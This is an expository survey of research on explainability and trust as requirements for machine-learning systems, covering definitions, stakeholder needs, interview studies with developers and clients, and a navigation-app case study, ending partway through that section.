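# Explainability and Trust as Requirements for Machine-Learning Systems

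## What it means to require explainability and trust

Organisations that buy machine-learning systems now ask for explainability and trust as well as accuracy, speed and low cost. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model wants its loan officers to understand the scores and to rely on them when that is justified. Its customers want to know the reasons for their results, and legislators have begun to demand similar explanations. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system has to do and for whom, turns these wishes into specifications that developers can implement and testers can check.

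A requirement describes what a system must do, or how well it must do it, in terms that someone can build to and check. Engineers find out what people need (elicitation), write it down as requirements (specification), and check that the requirements express the need (validation). A good requirement has an acceptance criterion, which is a test of whether the finished system meets the requirement.

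Textbooks divide requirements into functional and non-functional ones. A functional requirement concerns what the system does, such as saving a file. A non-functional requirement concerns a quality of the system, such as speed or safety. For example, the system may have to return a result within ten milliseconds, or keep the chance of a fatal error in any hour of operation below one in a hundred million. The division is hard to apply strictly, and explainability is one of the difficult cases.

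### Why learned systems raise the need

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers set the key requirements at the start, refine them at every stage and verify the code against them. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with how machine-learning models are developed. Developers train the model on data, measure its errors against criteria they chose beforehand, and repeat until it meets them. Nobody writes the rule by which the model tells a tumour from healthy tissue. Inspecting the model may not reveal that rule either, because its internal structure need not match the features a radiologist would look at. Some image classifiers change their answer when someone adds noise too faint for a human to see.

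Training also hides choices that would be visible as rules in ordinary software. The developer of a driverless car may accept many false alarms so that the car misses very few pedestrians. That may well be the right balance, but a passenger whose car keeps braking for pictures of people on the sides of buses cannot find out that the developer chose it.

Explainability and trust matter little in a music recommender, but they matter in systems that directly affect someone's well-being, life or liberty. Engineers call these systems critical or high-risk, though the EU AI Act gives "high-risk" its own legal meaning. Errors in these systems often affect people who cannot check them. McDermid and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It often wrongly gave high risk scores to black defendants and low ones to white defendants. A defendant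 cannot rerun the model with different inputs, and a judge who sees only a score has little basis for questioning it.

People who oversee or appeal decisions made with a model need more than its score. A judge or doctor who is supposed to overrule bad predictions needs to know what a prediction is based on, so they can compare that with what they know of the case. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which part to contest.

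Explanation tools can meet only part of a requirement for explainability. McDermid and colleagues point out that the usual technical methods describe how a model arrived at a prediction, which is different from justifying it. A tool may show that an applicant's postcode carried great weight, but the people who chose the data and trained the model have to say whether it should carry any. A requirement for justification therefore covers human decisions made during development, and adding a display to the finished model will not satisfy it.

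### Who needs an explanation

Five roles come up again and again:

- The client is the organisation that commissions, buys or deploys the system, such as a bank or a hospital.
- The end user works with the output: a doctor, a loan officer, a driver.
- The affected person is the one about whom somebody uses the output. A mortgage applicant or a prisoner may never see the system.
- The developer builds the system and repairs it.
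- The regulator sets the conditions for its use.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, use nearly the same five classes but call the client the "deployer". McDermid and colleagues add accident investigators, courts and insurers. One person can hold several roles. For example, the driver of a partly automated car uses its output and can also be harmed by its mistakes.

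Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications to identify what each class of stakeholder wants from explanations. Developers want to find bugs and improve accuracy. Users want a system they can work with and trust to the right degree. Affected people want fairness and the chance to give informed consent, deployers want acceptance and legal compliance, and regulators want to know who is accountable. These findings reflect the literature more than the stakeholders themselves, since the researchers filled gaps with what they call mostly common-sense assignments, and most of the publications claimed that explanations would help without testing it. Still, they show that stakeholders' aims can conflict, which matters for anyone writing requirements. A client who pays for the system and wants acceptance could be content with an explanation that reassures customers but gives them nothing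 they could use in an appeal.

### What counts as an explanation

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) proposes a definition general enough to cover all these groups. When someone fails to understand some aspect of a system, called the explanandum, an explanation is whatever removes that lack of understanding. More formally, a representation E of some information, such as a text, a picture or a spoken sentence, is an explanation of explanandum X for target group G if and only if processing E makes any representative member of G understand X.

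A second definition builds on this one. A system S is explainable by means M, with respect to X and G, if and only if M can produce an E that explains X to G.

One example is a car navigation system set to find the fastest way home. Its route leaves the freeway, follows a slower road and rejoins the freeway at the next opportunity. The driver wonders why the route does not stay on the freeway. The system is avoiding an accident on the skipped stretch, which was reported to it over the Traffic Message Channel, a radio service for traffic news.

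An engineer can read the log of those messages and see why the route changed, so for engineers the log is an explanation. It is not an explanation for the average driver, because it is too long and too technical. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident gives the driver the same fact at a glance. Whether the log is an explanation therefore depends on who reads it, even though the information and the explanandum are the same.

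Bohlender and Köhl also use the distinction between information and its representation to explain what makes an explanation faithful. Information in their sense is always true, but a representation can misrepresent. For example, the map might show the accident symbol when the system had actually left the freeway because of a wrong speed limit in its database. The driver would be satisfied but mistaken. A faithful explanation has to carry the information that bears on the explanandum, so M needs reliable access to the inside of the system.

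Under this definition, a purely spoken explanation is not an explanation for a deaf driver, because she cannot process it. But the definition refers to representative members of the group, with the knowledge and abilities typical of it, so one driver who cannot read maps does not disqualify the symbol. M need not be part of the system, so a printed manual written by engineers can make a system explainable, at least with respect to what it can and cannot do. If the system itself produces the explanation, Bohlender and Köhl call the system self-explainable.

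They also insist that the person must really understand, not just feel that they do. It is hard to tell the difference. One could look at what people can do afterwards, such as whether an engineer can find and repair a bug. But even this can mislead, because an engineer who is given the repair can apply it without understanding the bug.

A critic could object that this only replaces the problem of defining "explanation" with the problem of defining "understanding". Bohlender and Köhl concede this, but reply that understanding is more tangible and that psychologists already study it. Their reply is only partly satisfying as philosophy, but it is quite useful for requirements, because it implies that someone eventually has to test people from the target group. Inspecting a system's screens cannot establish that the system is explainable.

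Those who proposed the definition acknowledge a gap in it. M only has to be able to produce an explanation, so a navigation system that could show the symbol but never does would still count as explainable. Also in 2019, Köhl, Baum and colleagues developed the idea further in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. They found that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability, and they used a hypothetical hiring system to examine how to elicit, specify and verify it. Their long-term aim was a standard procedure for certifying that a system is explainable. Their version of the definition adds the context in which M produces the explanation and the context in which the person processes it, so a driver travelling at 120 kilometres an hour is a different case from the same driver sitting at the kitchen table.

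*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four such definitions and proposes a merged one. The paper separates the system that explains from the system being explained. In its example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart coffee machine, gives up, and later learns from an app on his phone that the machine was cleaning itself. The paper also requires only that an explanation contribute to understanding, because people usually reach understanding through several exchanges. This is realistic, but it makes the requirement easier to meet, since almost any relevant remark contributes something. Perhaps for this reason, the paper later adds that the contribution must be measurable and the information provably correct.

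Provable correctness is a reasonable demand for a coffee machine if its makers have an exact model of how it works. The demand is much harder to meet for a learned model. McDermid and colleagues note that the methods available for explaining such models are often approximations.

### What "the system shall be explainable" leaves out

Bohlender and Köhl conclude that explainability is relative because a system is explainable only in certain respects and to certain groups. The requirement "the system shall be explainable" is therefore incomplete, in roughly the same way as "the bridge shall be long enough". Developers cannot tell from it what to build, and testers cannot use it to show that a system falls short. The requirement needs at least five more details, and the freeway example shows how these differ between two groups. The entries for timing and testing are illustrations; the others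 follow Bohlender and Köhl.

| Blank | For the driver | For the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| To whom? | An average driver | An engineer who maintains the system |
| Of what? | Why the route leaves the freeway | Why the route leaves the freeway |
| When? | Before the exit | Afterwards, on request |
| In what form? | A symbol on the map | The log of traffic messages |
| How tested? | Share of drivers in a trial who can give the reason after one glance | Share of engineers who can trace the detour to the right message |

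In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) draw on practice to identify much the same blanks and add one more, the level of detail. Teams get inconsistent results that nobody can validate if they leave the blanks open, and may ask for something infeasible if they fill them too tightly. To help teams word requirements, the guideline in the paper lists ten properties, including that a requirement should have only one interpretation, cover only one thing and come with measurable criteria. The researchers also built the guideline into a drafting tool that runs on a language model.

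One requirement that came out of this tool called for explanations inside a mathematics app to make its interface easier to understand, and suggested tooltips and clearer error messages. It didn't specify which parts of the interface confused people, when the explanations should appear or how to verify that they worked. The 18 developers who rated the requirements gave it the lowest score for how much it would help them implement it. People writing requirements without a tool made for the purpose will leave such gaps too.

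A well-worded requirement may still not match a real need, and nobody can judge from the text alone whether it does. Obaidi and colleagues therefore left correctness out of the guideline, although 20 practitioners in their survey put it among the most important properties of a requirement. Asking users directly whether they want an explanation helps less than one would expect. They tend to say yes whenever someone offers one, because the drawbacks do not occur to them at that moment.

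Leue and colleagues break explainability into nine sub-requirements, including content, presentation, timing, scope and correctness. The standards body ISO (2025) has published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, on ways to achieve different stakeholders' explainability objectives.

For machine-learning models, there are some standard answers to what should be explained and in what form. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, such as which factors matter most across all loan applications. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the refusal of one loan. Feature attribution is a form of local explanation that gives each input a share of the output. For example, a low income might account for most of a bad score. SHAP and LIME are common methods for calculating these shares. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for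 the output to change, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with an income 3,000 euros higher.

Whether someone needs a global or a local explanation depends on what they have to do next. Ward says in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, that developers mostly need global explanations, to foresee where a model will go wrong, and that end users need local ones. McDermid and colleagues add that timing matters. A regulator who has to approve a system needs a global explanation before anyone uses it. A doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction needs a local one at that moment, and a person who wants to challenge a decision needs a local one afterwards. The needs of a client choosing between two products are closer to the regulator's than to those of its own staff, which is one reason why a system the client considers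 explainable can give its end users no explanation they can use.

### A quality or a function?

Most writers classify explainability as a non-functional requirement. Bohlender and Köhl do so, Köhl and colleagues do so in their title, and *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) still presents this as the accepted view in requirements engineering. The classification is useful because it places explainability among the qualities that engineers trade off against one another. *Identifying Explanation Needs* cites a literature review which found that explanations can make software more transparent and easier to learn, but can also harm its performance and security and raise development costs. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) lists precision as another quality that may suffer. It also describes a proposal by Köhl and colleagues to draw such conflicts in a softgoal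 graph, a diagram that shows how pursuing one quality helps or hinders the others.

Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, propose treating explainability as an essential functional requirement instead, as part of a taxonomy that combines the views of lawyers, end users and machine-learning engineers. The navigation system shows the appeal of this idea. Putting an accident symbol on the map when the route leaves the freeway is a function with a trigger and an output, so a developer can be assigned to build it. A general quality called "explainability" can easily concern everyone without being assigned to anyone.

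Under a purely functional reading, the system could show the symbol every time and pass every test but leave drivers as puzzled as before. By Bohlender and Köhl's definition, the symbol would then not be an explanation. Obaidi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explainability requirement: a direct reply to the user, an explanation inside the application, and a change to the system that removes the need for an explanation. As an example of the third, a navigation system that kept drivers on the freeway unless a detour saved at least ten minutes would puzzle fewer of them.

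It seems best to state explainability as a high-level quality requirement that specifies who must understand what, and to list under it the functions that achieve this. Including both matters more than whether explainability is labelled a quality or a function, because developers need something definite to build and testers need a reason to check whether anyone understood.

### Trust, and why engineers should require something else

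People often want explainability because they expect it to produce trust. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call this the explainability-trust hypothesis in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* and quote a dozen publications that assert it more or less explicitly. Whether it holds depends on what "trust" means, and people use the word for several different things in everyday speech.

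Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake could do harm. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) makes this risk a condition of trust. A loan officer who relies on a credit score runs the risk that the borrower defaults, and she can trust the score only if she sees a default as both undesirable and possible. Without risk there is no trust, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. The paper also holds that people always trust a system to keep a particular contract, such as "the scores are correct" or "the scores do not discriminate by race", and that anyone who discusses trust should make the contract explicit.

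Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Jacovi and Miller call a model trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Kästner and colleagues add a condition about the person: a system is trustworthy to a stakeholder in a context if and only if it works properly there and the stakeholder would be justified in believing that it does. A cancer-detection system can therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to the oncologist who has no insight into it. "Works properly" is deliberately vague and covers more than the written requirements. A hiring system, for example, has to be fair even if nobody wrote that down. Because of the second condition, the same model may be trustworthy to a bank that has test reports but not to an applicant who has only a two-line letter.

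Reliance is acting on a system's output. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician accepting a system's prediction. Unlike trust, reliance can be seen and counted. The two often go together, but a clerk may follow a score she distrusts because her manager told her to. Everett, Claessens and colleagues likewise distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*.

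Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and Miller illustrate unwarranted trust with the example of a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both better models and better-looking interfaces, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. If a user trusts a model because of its interface, that trust is unwarranted even if the model is good, because the user would trust a worse model with the same interface just as much.

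The main reason not to write "users shall trust the system" into a specification is that a company could meet that requirement with a better screen or an advertising campaign. Kästner and colleagues observe that trust depends on marketing, people's earlier experiences and what their friends think, most of which designers cannot control, but that designers have considerable control over whether the system works and what evidence comes with it. Hoppe (2024), in *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, similarly distinguishes the personal judgements on which trust rests from the measurable parameters that make up technical trustworthiness.

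Kästner and colleagues also give a moral argument. A judge may put great trust in a racist system, but a sound system in the same court would do less wrong even if the judge distrusted it. Finally, trust gained through persuasion is likely to break when the system fails, while a system that works well can earn trust over time.

The moral argument is weaker than the rest. A sound system that everyone ignores does little good, as Kästner and colleagues' own example shows. In it, an elderly driver refuses to follow a navigation system she knows to be reliable. They also say that ideally one wants both trustworthiness and trust. Warranted trust is the better target because it covers the driver who trusts too little as well as the judge who trusts too much.

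Kästner and colleagues found mixed evidence for the hypothesis that explanations produce trust. Some studies report more trust, others report no effect, and one found that too much information eroded trust. An explanation may fail to increase trust because the person already trusts the system completely or doesn't understand the explanation. It may also reveal a fault, in which case trust ought to fall. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) treats revealing faults as a second use of explanations, citing an example in which an explanation exposed a wrong causal relation behind an automated decision. That explanation would fail a requirement that explanations "shall increase trust". *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) found that researchers also seldom examine whether the explanations themselves are accurate.

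Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, defend a more careful version of the claim that explainability is linked to trust. They take trusting a system to mean using it without constantly monitoring it, and they argue that an explanation contributes to trust by helping to justify the belief that the system is trustworthy. Kästner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that accurate explanations can give people grounds for believing that a system works, whether or not they come to trust it.

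Jacovi and Miller distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model reasons as one thinks it should, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its results. People trust some doctors because they cite respectable studies and others because they have a long record of correct diagnoses. Kelly applies the distinction to medicine in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*. Someone who does not know what good reasoning on a task looks like gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest model, so test results may do more for them than any explanation. This is a serious argument against demanding explanations everywhere. It works better for a client deciding whether to buy a system than for a person who has been refused a loan, because a record of 95 per cent correct decisions does not help that person find out whether their own refusal was a mistake.

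Jacovi and Miller also propose testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, changing the quality of the model, and measuring trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. A bank could give its loan officers a sound model and a deliberately damaged one behind identical screens, and accept the system only if they follow the damaged one less often. But a bank can't try out a damaged model on real applicants, and in a simulation where nobody loses money the officers run no risk, so by Jacovi and Miller's own definition there is no trust to measure.

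## What clients and end users ask for, according to the people who build the systems

Most evidence about what companies want when they ask for explainability comes from the developers who receive the requests. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 such developers at 11 companies, nine of which were German. Nine interviewees worked for firms that supply AI systems to other businesses, four in the car industry and one for a policymaking agency. The interviews lasted 35 to 55 minutes and covered what explainability meant to each person, who asked for it, how they provided it and what got in the way.

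The definitions of explainability varied widely. Five people tied it to transparency and trust. Six defined it as understanding how a system reached a decision, so that users can follow the result or developers can debug the model. Two meant showing which data a model uses and how they affect its output. One, an architect working on autonomous driving, meant preventing bias against people. Each person described the needs of their own job and audience. A client who asked two of these developers for "an explainable system" could easily get a debugging tool from one and a fairness check from the other.

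### Where the requests come from

Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues sorted the requests into six groups according to what prompted them.

| Source of the request | What prompts it | What developers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Client and business | Customers have business decisions to make | Meetings, plots, rules, "what if" explanations |
| Users | People have to accept the system and work with it | Plain language, context, test results |
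| Law and regulation | A law requires an explanation | SHAP, LIME, plots, statistics |
| Risk | The system could harm people | Visualisations, pilot tests |
| Ethics and safety | The system may be biased | Technical ideas put into everyday words |
| Internal standards | Company rules, or data scientists' own needs | SHAP, custom dashboards |

Ten of the 14 said they struggled to explain their systems to non-technical people such as business teams, regulators and customers. "The knowledge gap is the biggest gripe in the industry," one said. Seven complained that no standard approaches exist, so they have to work out what to explain and to whom for each new project. Six had trouble understanding complex models themselves. Five found it hard to balance explainability against other qualities, and five found it hard to win people's trust.

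The table separates clients from end users more cleanly than the study does. Several developers spoke of "the client or end-user" as if they were one party, and one counted business teams and regulators among the "end users". The difference shows up mainly in the questions developers remember each group asking.

### What clients want to know

Clients mostly ask about the system as a whole, because they have to decide whether to buy it, approve it or keep it. *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 30 employees of one large technology and consulting company who had worked on AI projects involving text. Their clients often opened with some version of "what can the AI do?", and one researcher usually replied by asking what data the client had. Medical specialists on one project wanted to know more about the public dataset behind the model,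 to judge whether the model would work on their own records. Other clients asked how they could know a model was safe to use and whether it complied with data protection law.

After deployment, clients asked about results that surprised them. One system drew up lists of leading medical experts for pharmaceutical companies, and customers demanded an explanation when a name they expected was missing. Clients also wanted explanations they could act on. A data scientist recalled them asking whether their business could change the feature an explanation pointed to. An explanation might correctly show that a loan model gives weight to an applicant's number of dependents, for example, but the bank can't change that number.

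Clients also need help understanding what the performance figures mean, which SHAP and LIME don't address. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. One, who had over 20 years of experience, said, "The customers don't understand the performance measures." If 10 per cent of the entries in a database are wrong, a program that never reports an error is useless but still right 90 per cent of the time.

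The same data scientist preferred to give customers a figure called lift, which measures how much better a model does than random choice. If women between 20 and 40 make up 15 per cent of a population, and 60 per cent of the people a model picks out belong to that group, the lift is 60 / 15 = 4. A customer who hears only "60 per cent" may think the model is poor. For a client who has to set an acceptance criterion, this sort of explanation probably matters more than any account of how the model works internally.

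### What end users want to know

End users usually have to act on a single output. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including several who built models for hospitals and banks. A data scientist in healthcare had learned from doctors that they always looked at five things, and that a prediction had to come with them. A ranking of 200 features was no use to the doctors, nor was a top ten they couldn't act on. They also wanted to know what they could change about the patient's condition.

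In banks, the end users are often the representatives who deal with customers. They need a reason to give customers when the model rejects a loan application. They also have a strong interest in granting more loans, so they look for explanations that tell them how to turn a refusal into an approval. One interviewee said the sales staff were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was. The bank, as the client, may not want this kind of explanation, since staff could use it to coach weak applicants on how to get the model's approval.

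End users also often have to pass the explanation on to someone else. An engineer who stops an oil pump because a model predicts a fault will have to tell a manager why, since stopping the pump costs money. The engineer needs reasons the manager will accept, in terms used in the oil business.

Developers have few established ways to meet these needs. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues conclude that data scientists may use SHAP or LIME for legal and technical audiences but have no standard method for end users. The gap between audiences looks smaller in their data. Five of the seven developers who explained things to end users reported no standard practice, but so did four of the eight who explained things to engineers (one developer did both). Elsewhere in the interviews, two of those four mentioned using SHAP.

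SHAP and LIME don't work well for everyone on the client's side either. A product manager in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study showed a chart of LIME percentages to business users, who found it confusing, partly because the percentages didn't add up to the model's confidence rating. They asked for a short text instead. A data scientist in finance had a more basic complaint, telling Hong and colleagues that LIME gave very different results on each run. So the people who buy a system may be no better able to read these outputs than the people who use it. The two groups differ more reliably in the decisions they have to make than in their knowledge of machine learning.

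### People who are neither client nor end user

Besides clients and end users, many people inside a company ask for explanations. Hong and colleagues call one such group "model breakers" because their job is to find problems with a model before anyone relies on it. They include subject-matter experts, product managers, who check that the model serves the business goals, and auditors, who check that it is legal. In heavily regulated industries, some developers and auditors write a "model white paper" together before training starts. It explains what each feature means, how the developers constructed it and why using it doesn't risk breaking the law, reasons that no explanation tool could extract from the finished model.

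A client organisation can also contain several audiences. One product manager told Dhanorkar and colleagues about three at a single client: the data scientist who develops the model, the business owner, and a validator from risk management who knows the regulations. In another engagement, a specialist in the client's data science team was responsible for the model at first, but IT staff with little experience of AI later took over. An explanation that satisfied the specialist could have been useless to the IT staff.

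Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, studied systems built on large language models, where one company often builds on another's model. They interviewed 71 people at 10 organisations, including legal teams and product managers. They give the example of a legal team that has to find out how another company collected its training data, to check that the company respected licences and data labellers' labour rights. Product managers and designers wanted information they could pass on to customers or an ethics review board.

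Of the participants, 53 per cent mentioned the design decisions behind the model, 47 per cent mentioned the reasons for its outputs, and only 2 per cent mentioned a confidence value for each output. The study provides little evidence about end users. All of the end users in its breakdown wanted to know who had created the model, but only 2 per cent of all participants did, so the breakdown can include only one or two end users.

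Hong and colleagues also found that explanations build trust between coworkers. A data scientist who had worked on customer models at several large companies gave the legal and compliance teams plots that they could take to their superiors. Over time, these teams came to trust him and allowed him more freedom in which models he used. Their trust was reasonable if they understood the plots. But a few interviewees implied that merely including an explanation reassured people because it looked like due diligence, whether or not it explained any particular decision. A polished interface also produces this kind of unwarranted trust.

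### Accepting a less accurate model

Seven of the 14 developers in Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues' study said that more explainability often means less accuracy. One said that "better explainability leads to poor results". The usual reasoning is that complex models predict better but are harder to understand, so a developer who has to explain a model picks a simpler one.

Some clients apparently accept less accurate predictions in exchange for a model that is easier to explain. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees had spent four years in finance building systems that assess creditworthiness and the risk of loan losses. This person's team often constrained its models to show clear relations between inputs and outputs. The constraint reduced predictive power, but customers usually favoured it. This is one developer's account of customers, and it includes no figure for how much accuracy they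 gave up. Their preference might well change if the loss were larger.

More recently, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 executives, developers, regulators and other finance professionals, most of them in Europe, for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*. They asked participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion and did not analyze them statistically. Many participants treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anyone considers using it. Ease of understanding then decided whether people adopted it.

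This finding can be reconciled with the finance customers' preference for the weaker model if the law is why those customers want explanations. A consultant who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that a system without explainability would not get approval. A bank that needs such approval can't really choose a more accurate model that it can't explain. Clients seem to feel less of this pressure where regulation is lighter. One participant, speaking of a market where "the regime here is still weak", said, "I don't really get the questions."

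Pressure to explain a model can come from business colleagues as well as from the regulator. In one project in Asia, a team used a complex model to pre-approve bank customers based on data such as how often they logged in to the bank's app. The bank's credit card base grew by 40 per cent. But the team first had to convince its business colleagues, who were used to the coefficients of simple regression models and could not understand SHAP plots. A team member translated the plots by hand into three kinds of relationship (linear, inverse and complex), and the bank kept its accurate model.

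The example shows why the trade-off is less general than developers' remarks suggest. Accuracy suffers when a developer replaces a complex model with a simpler one, though the loss may be small. Evite and colleagues cite research in finance that found some interpretable models perform very well. If the developer keeps the complex model and adds SHAP afterwards, the predictions don't change, but the explanation may misrepresent the model. Some of the finance professionals were using language models to turn SHAP values into readable text. One warned that this text may bear little relation to the actual input and stressed that someone has to keep checking it by hand.

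### Explanations that reveal too much

Nine of the 14 developers in Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues' study worried that explanations can harm security and privacy, a more common concern than accuracy. One had worked on detecting fraud in car insurance. If the insurer gives detailed reasons for flagging a claim, fraudsters can learn what to avoid next time. But honest customers flagged by mistake need those same details to defend their claim. The developer accepted that some explanation might still be necessary to answer customers' concerns and for legal reasons.

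The client in that example wants to withhold information, but in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews the supplier withheld it from the client because the models were proprietary. One researcher said that they never got "into the weeds" with clients. Explanations can also expose third parties. On a project that predicted employee engagement from posts on a company's internal forum, the features in an explanation could have revealed who wrote a post.

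Suppliers' caution affects what buyers get to read. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, publishes a form with 23 open questions for companies that want to sell them AI systems. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms. Most described clearly enough what the system was for, and 16 got full marks for this. But 21 gave no performance results, although the coalition asks for them, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One company that did give a number reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of little use to a buyer without a description of the test.

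The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors had reasons to be careful, including legal risk and competition, and many treated the form as advertising because the coalition makes completed forms public and searchable. Some agencies responded by using the answers as a starting point for further questions, which is sensible but requires staff who know what to ask.

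### What clients and end users say for themselves

Developers' accounts of their customers are second-hand. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that they were unable to interview any clients or end users. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), which compares software providers with dairy farmers, notes that little research examines how end users receive the explanations developers build into real systems.

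The public buyers in Kuehnert and colleagues' study broadly confirm what developers report about clients, but they differ in what they want to know. A finance specialist for a small city had no interest in how the AI worked and asked only "how does it solve the problem?" The manager of a larger city's AI programme was always thinking about training data, because of the risk to women and people of colour. A requirement written for one of these clients would not satisfy the other.

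End users differ from one another just as much. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that, among workers who kept the final say over decisions, experts wanted an AI assistant to help them verify their own judgement, while trainees wanted it to help them learn how to make the decision. The same explanation could slow down an expert and still not tell a trainee enough. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), end users consistently asked for explanations that would support their practical reasoning and help them document it, which fits the engineer who has to justify stopping the pump.

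Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, give the most reason to doubt that clients and end users want clearly different things. They interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them military ones. People in procurement wanted to know how the system works overall, what its limits are and whether its training data suit the intended use. End users wanted explanations of particular outputs, but also wanted to know how the system works overall and to try it on different inputs. Both groups wanted access to engineers they trusted. Almost all of the participants had held more than one role, which may partly explain the overlap.

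These findings suggest that end users, as well as clients, should get global explanations. A doctor who doesn't know which patients a model tends to fail on will have trouble judging its prediction for a particular patient. End users still need local explanations far more often than clients do.

### When an explanation is needed

Vogelsang and Borg point out that machine-learning researchers work on how to explain models and predictions but neglect to specify which situations demand an explanation. They want requirements engineers to find this out from users. This matters because explanations take time to read. Many explainable systems display them permanently, but only about half of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Obaidi and colleagues warn that people tend to say yes when someone offers them an explanation. The real share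 may therefore be even lower.

Interviews with developers suggest some events that could trigger an explanation. A strategist in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study observed that people need an explanation when something surprises them and otherwise take little notice. Hong and colleagues' interviewees described two specific cases, one in which a doctor disagrees with the model and another in which the model refuses a loan that a bank representative hoped to grant. A requirement could name such a trigger, for example, "The representative shall see the main reasons for every refusal before speaking to the customer."

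*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), an interview study with doctors and teachers, offers a way to find such triggers. It notes that non-technical users often can't describe the algorithm they need but can say what they want to do with a system in a familiar situation. The researchers therefore gave teachers a scenario in which an AI system recommends computer science courses for students, and asked what they would do and what they would need to know.

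People can only ask for what they know might matter. Several organisations that deploy language models told Balayn and colleagues that they weren't aware of the harms these systems could cause, and so couldn't ask about them. The researchers therefore think that regulators can't rely only on what people say they need when deciding what companies must explain.

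## A navigation app: from users' questions to tested requirements

Some researchers have asked users what they want explained instead of relying on developers' accounts, and several of their studies concern navigation apps. These apps are low-risk, since a driver who doesn't understand a detour can ignore it and usually loses a few minutes at most. They make a good first case because researchers have documented how users' questions led to a tested explanation. Most of this work comes from a group at Leibniz University Hannover in Germany. The group studies explainability in software generally, so not all the programs it examined use machine learning.

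### A definition that includes the explainer

The group started from Köhl and colleagues' definition of explainability. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) developed it further in *Exploring Explainability*, using 229 papers and a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. Their version keeps the aspect, the audience and the context but replaces the means M with an explainer E. The system is explainable if and only if E gives the audience a body of information that enables them to understand the aspect.

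On a broad reading of the definition, the explainer can be a person. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, give the example of a medical system that shows a patient findings the patient can't interpret without a physician's help. On this reading, the system is explainable to the patient because the physician understands the output and can explain it. Chazette et al. prefer a narrower reading for their own work, on which a system meant for patients has to explain itself in words that patients understand.

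A client may well prefer the broad reading, since training staff can be cheaper than changing software. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Deters and colleagues, 2025) applies this reading to Graphmasters, a company in Hanover that makes the NUNAV navigation apps. In the paper's version, the app's route guidance is explainable to a driver only if a member of the support team can help the driver understand it, through a support article or a reply in an app store. A company could meet this definition and still leave drivers puzzled when they have to decide, because a reply in an app store won't reach them before the next exit.

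### What users hope for and what they fear

In *Explainability as a non-functional requirement: challenges and recommendations*, Chazette and Schneider (2020) surveyed 107 people online in late 2018 to find out whether users want explanations at all. Ninety were in Brazil and 17 in Germany. Participants imagined that a navigation system had suggested an unfamiliar route for a journey they had made before. All considered the case of a pedestrian using public transport and a smartphone. The 20 who used a built-in car navigation system also considered the case of a driver.

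Of the 107 smartphone users, 72 said they would be interested or extremely interested in an explanation, as did 19 of the 20 drivers. Chazette and Schneider suggest that drivers feel the need more urgently because they have less time to decide. When asked what a good explanation would contain, people mostly wanted to know why the route had changed (55 of 103 coded statements) or what information the change was based on (36). Only 12 statements concerned how the algorithm worked. This supports the developers who said that end users want reasons for a particular output, and it suggests that most end users would have little use for a detailed account of the routing method.

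Two thirds of participants wanted explanations only on request, and 28 per cent wanted them only when something exceptional happened. A system that provides explanations on request must be able to explain much of its behaviour, because its developers can't know in advance what users will ask. Explanations on request also suit pedestrians better than drivers, who have to keep their eyes on the road.

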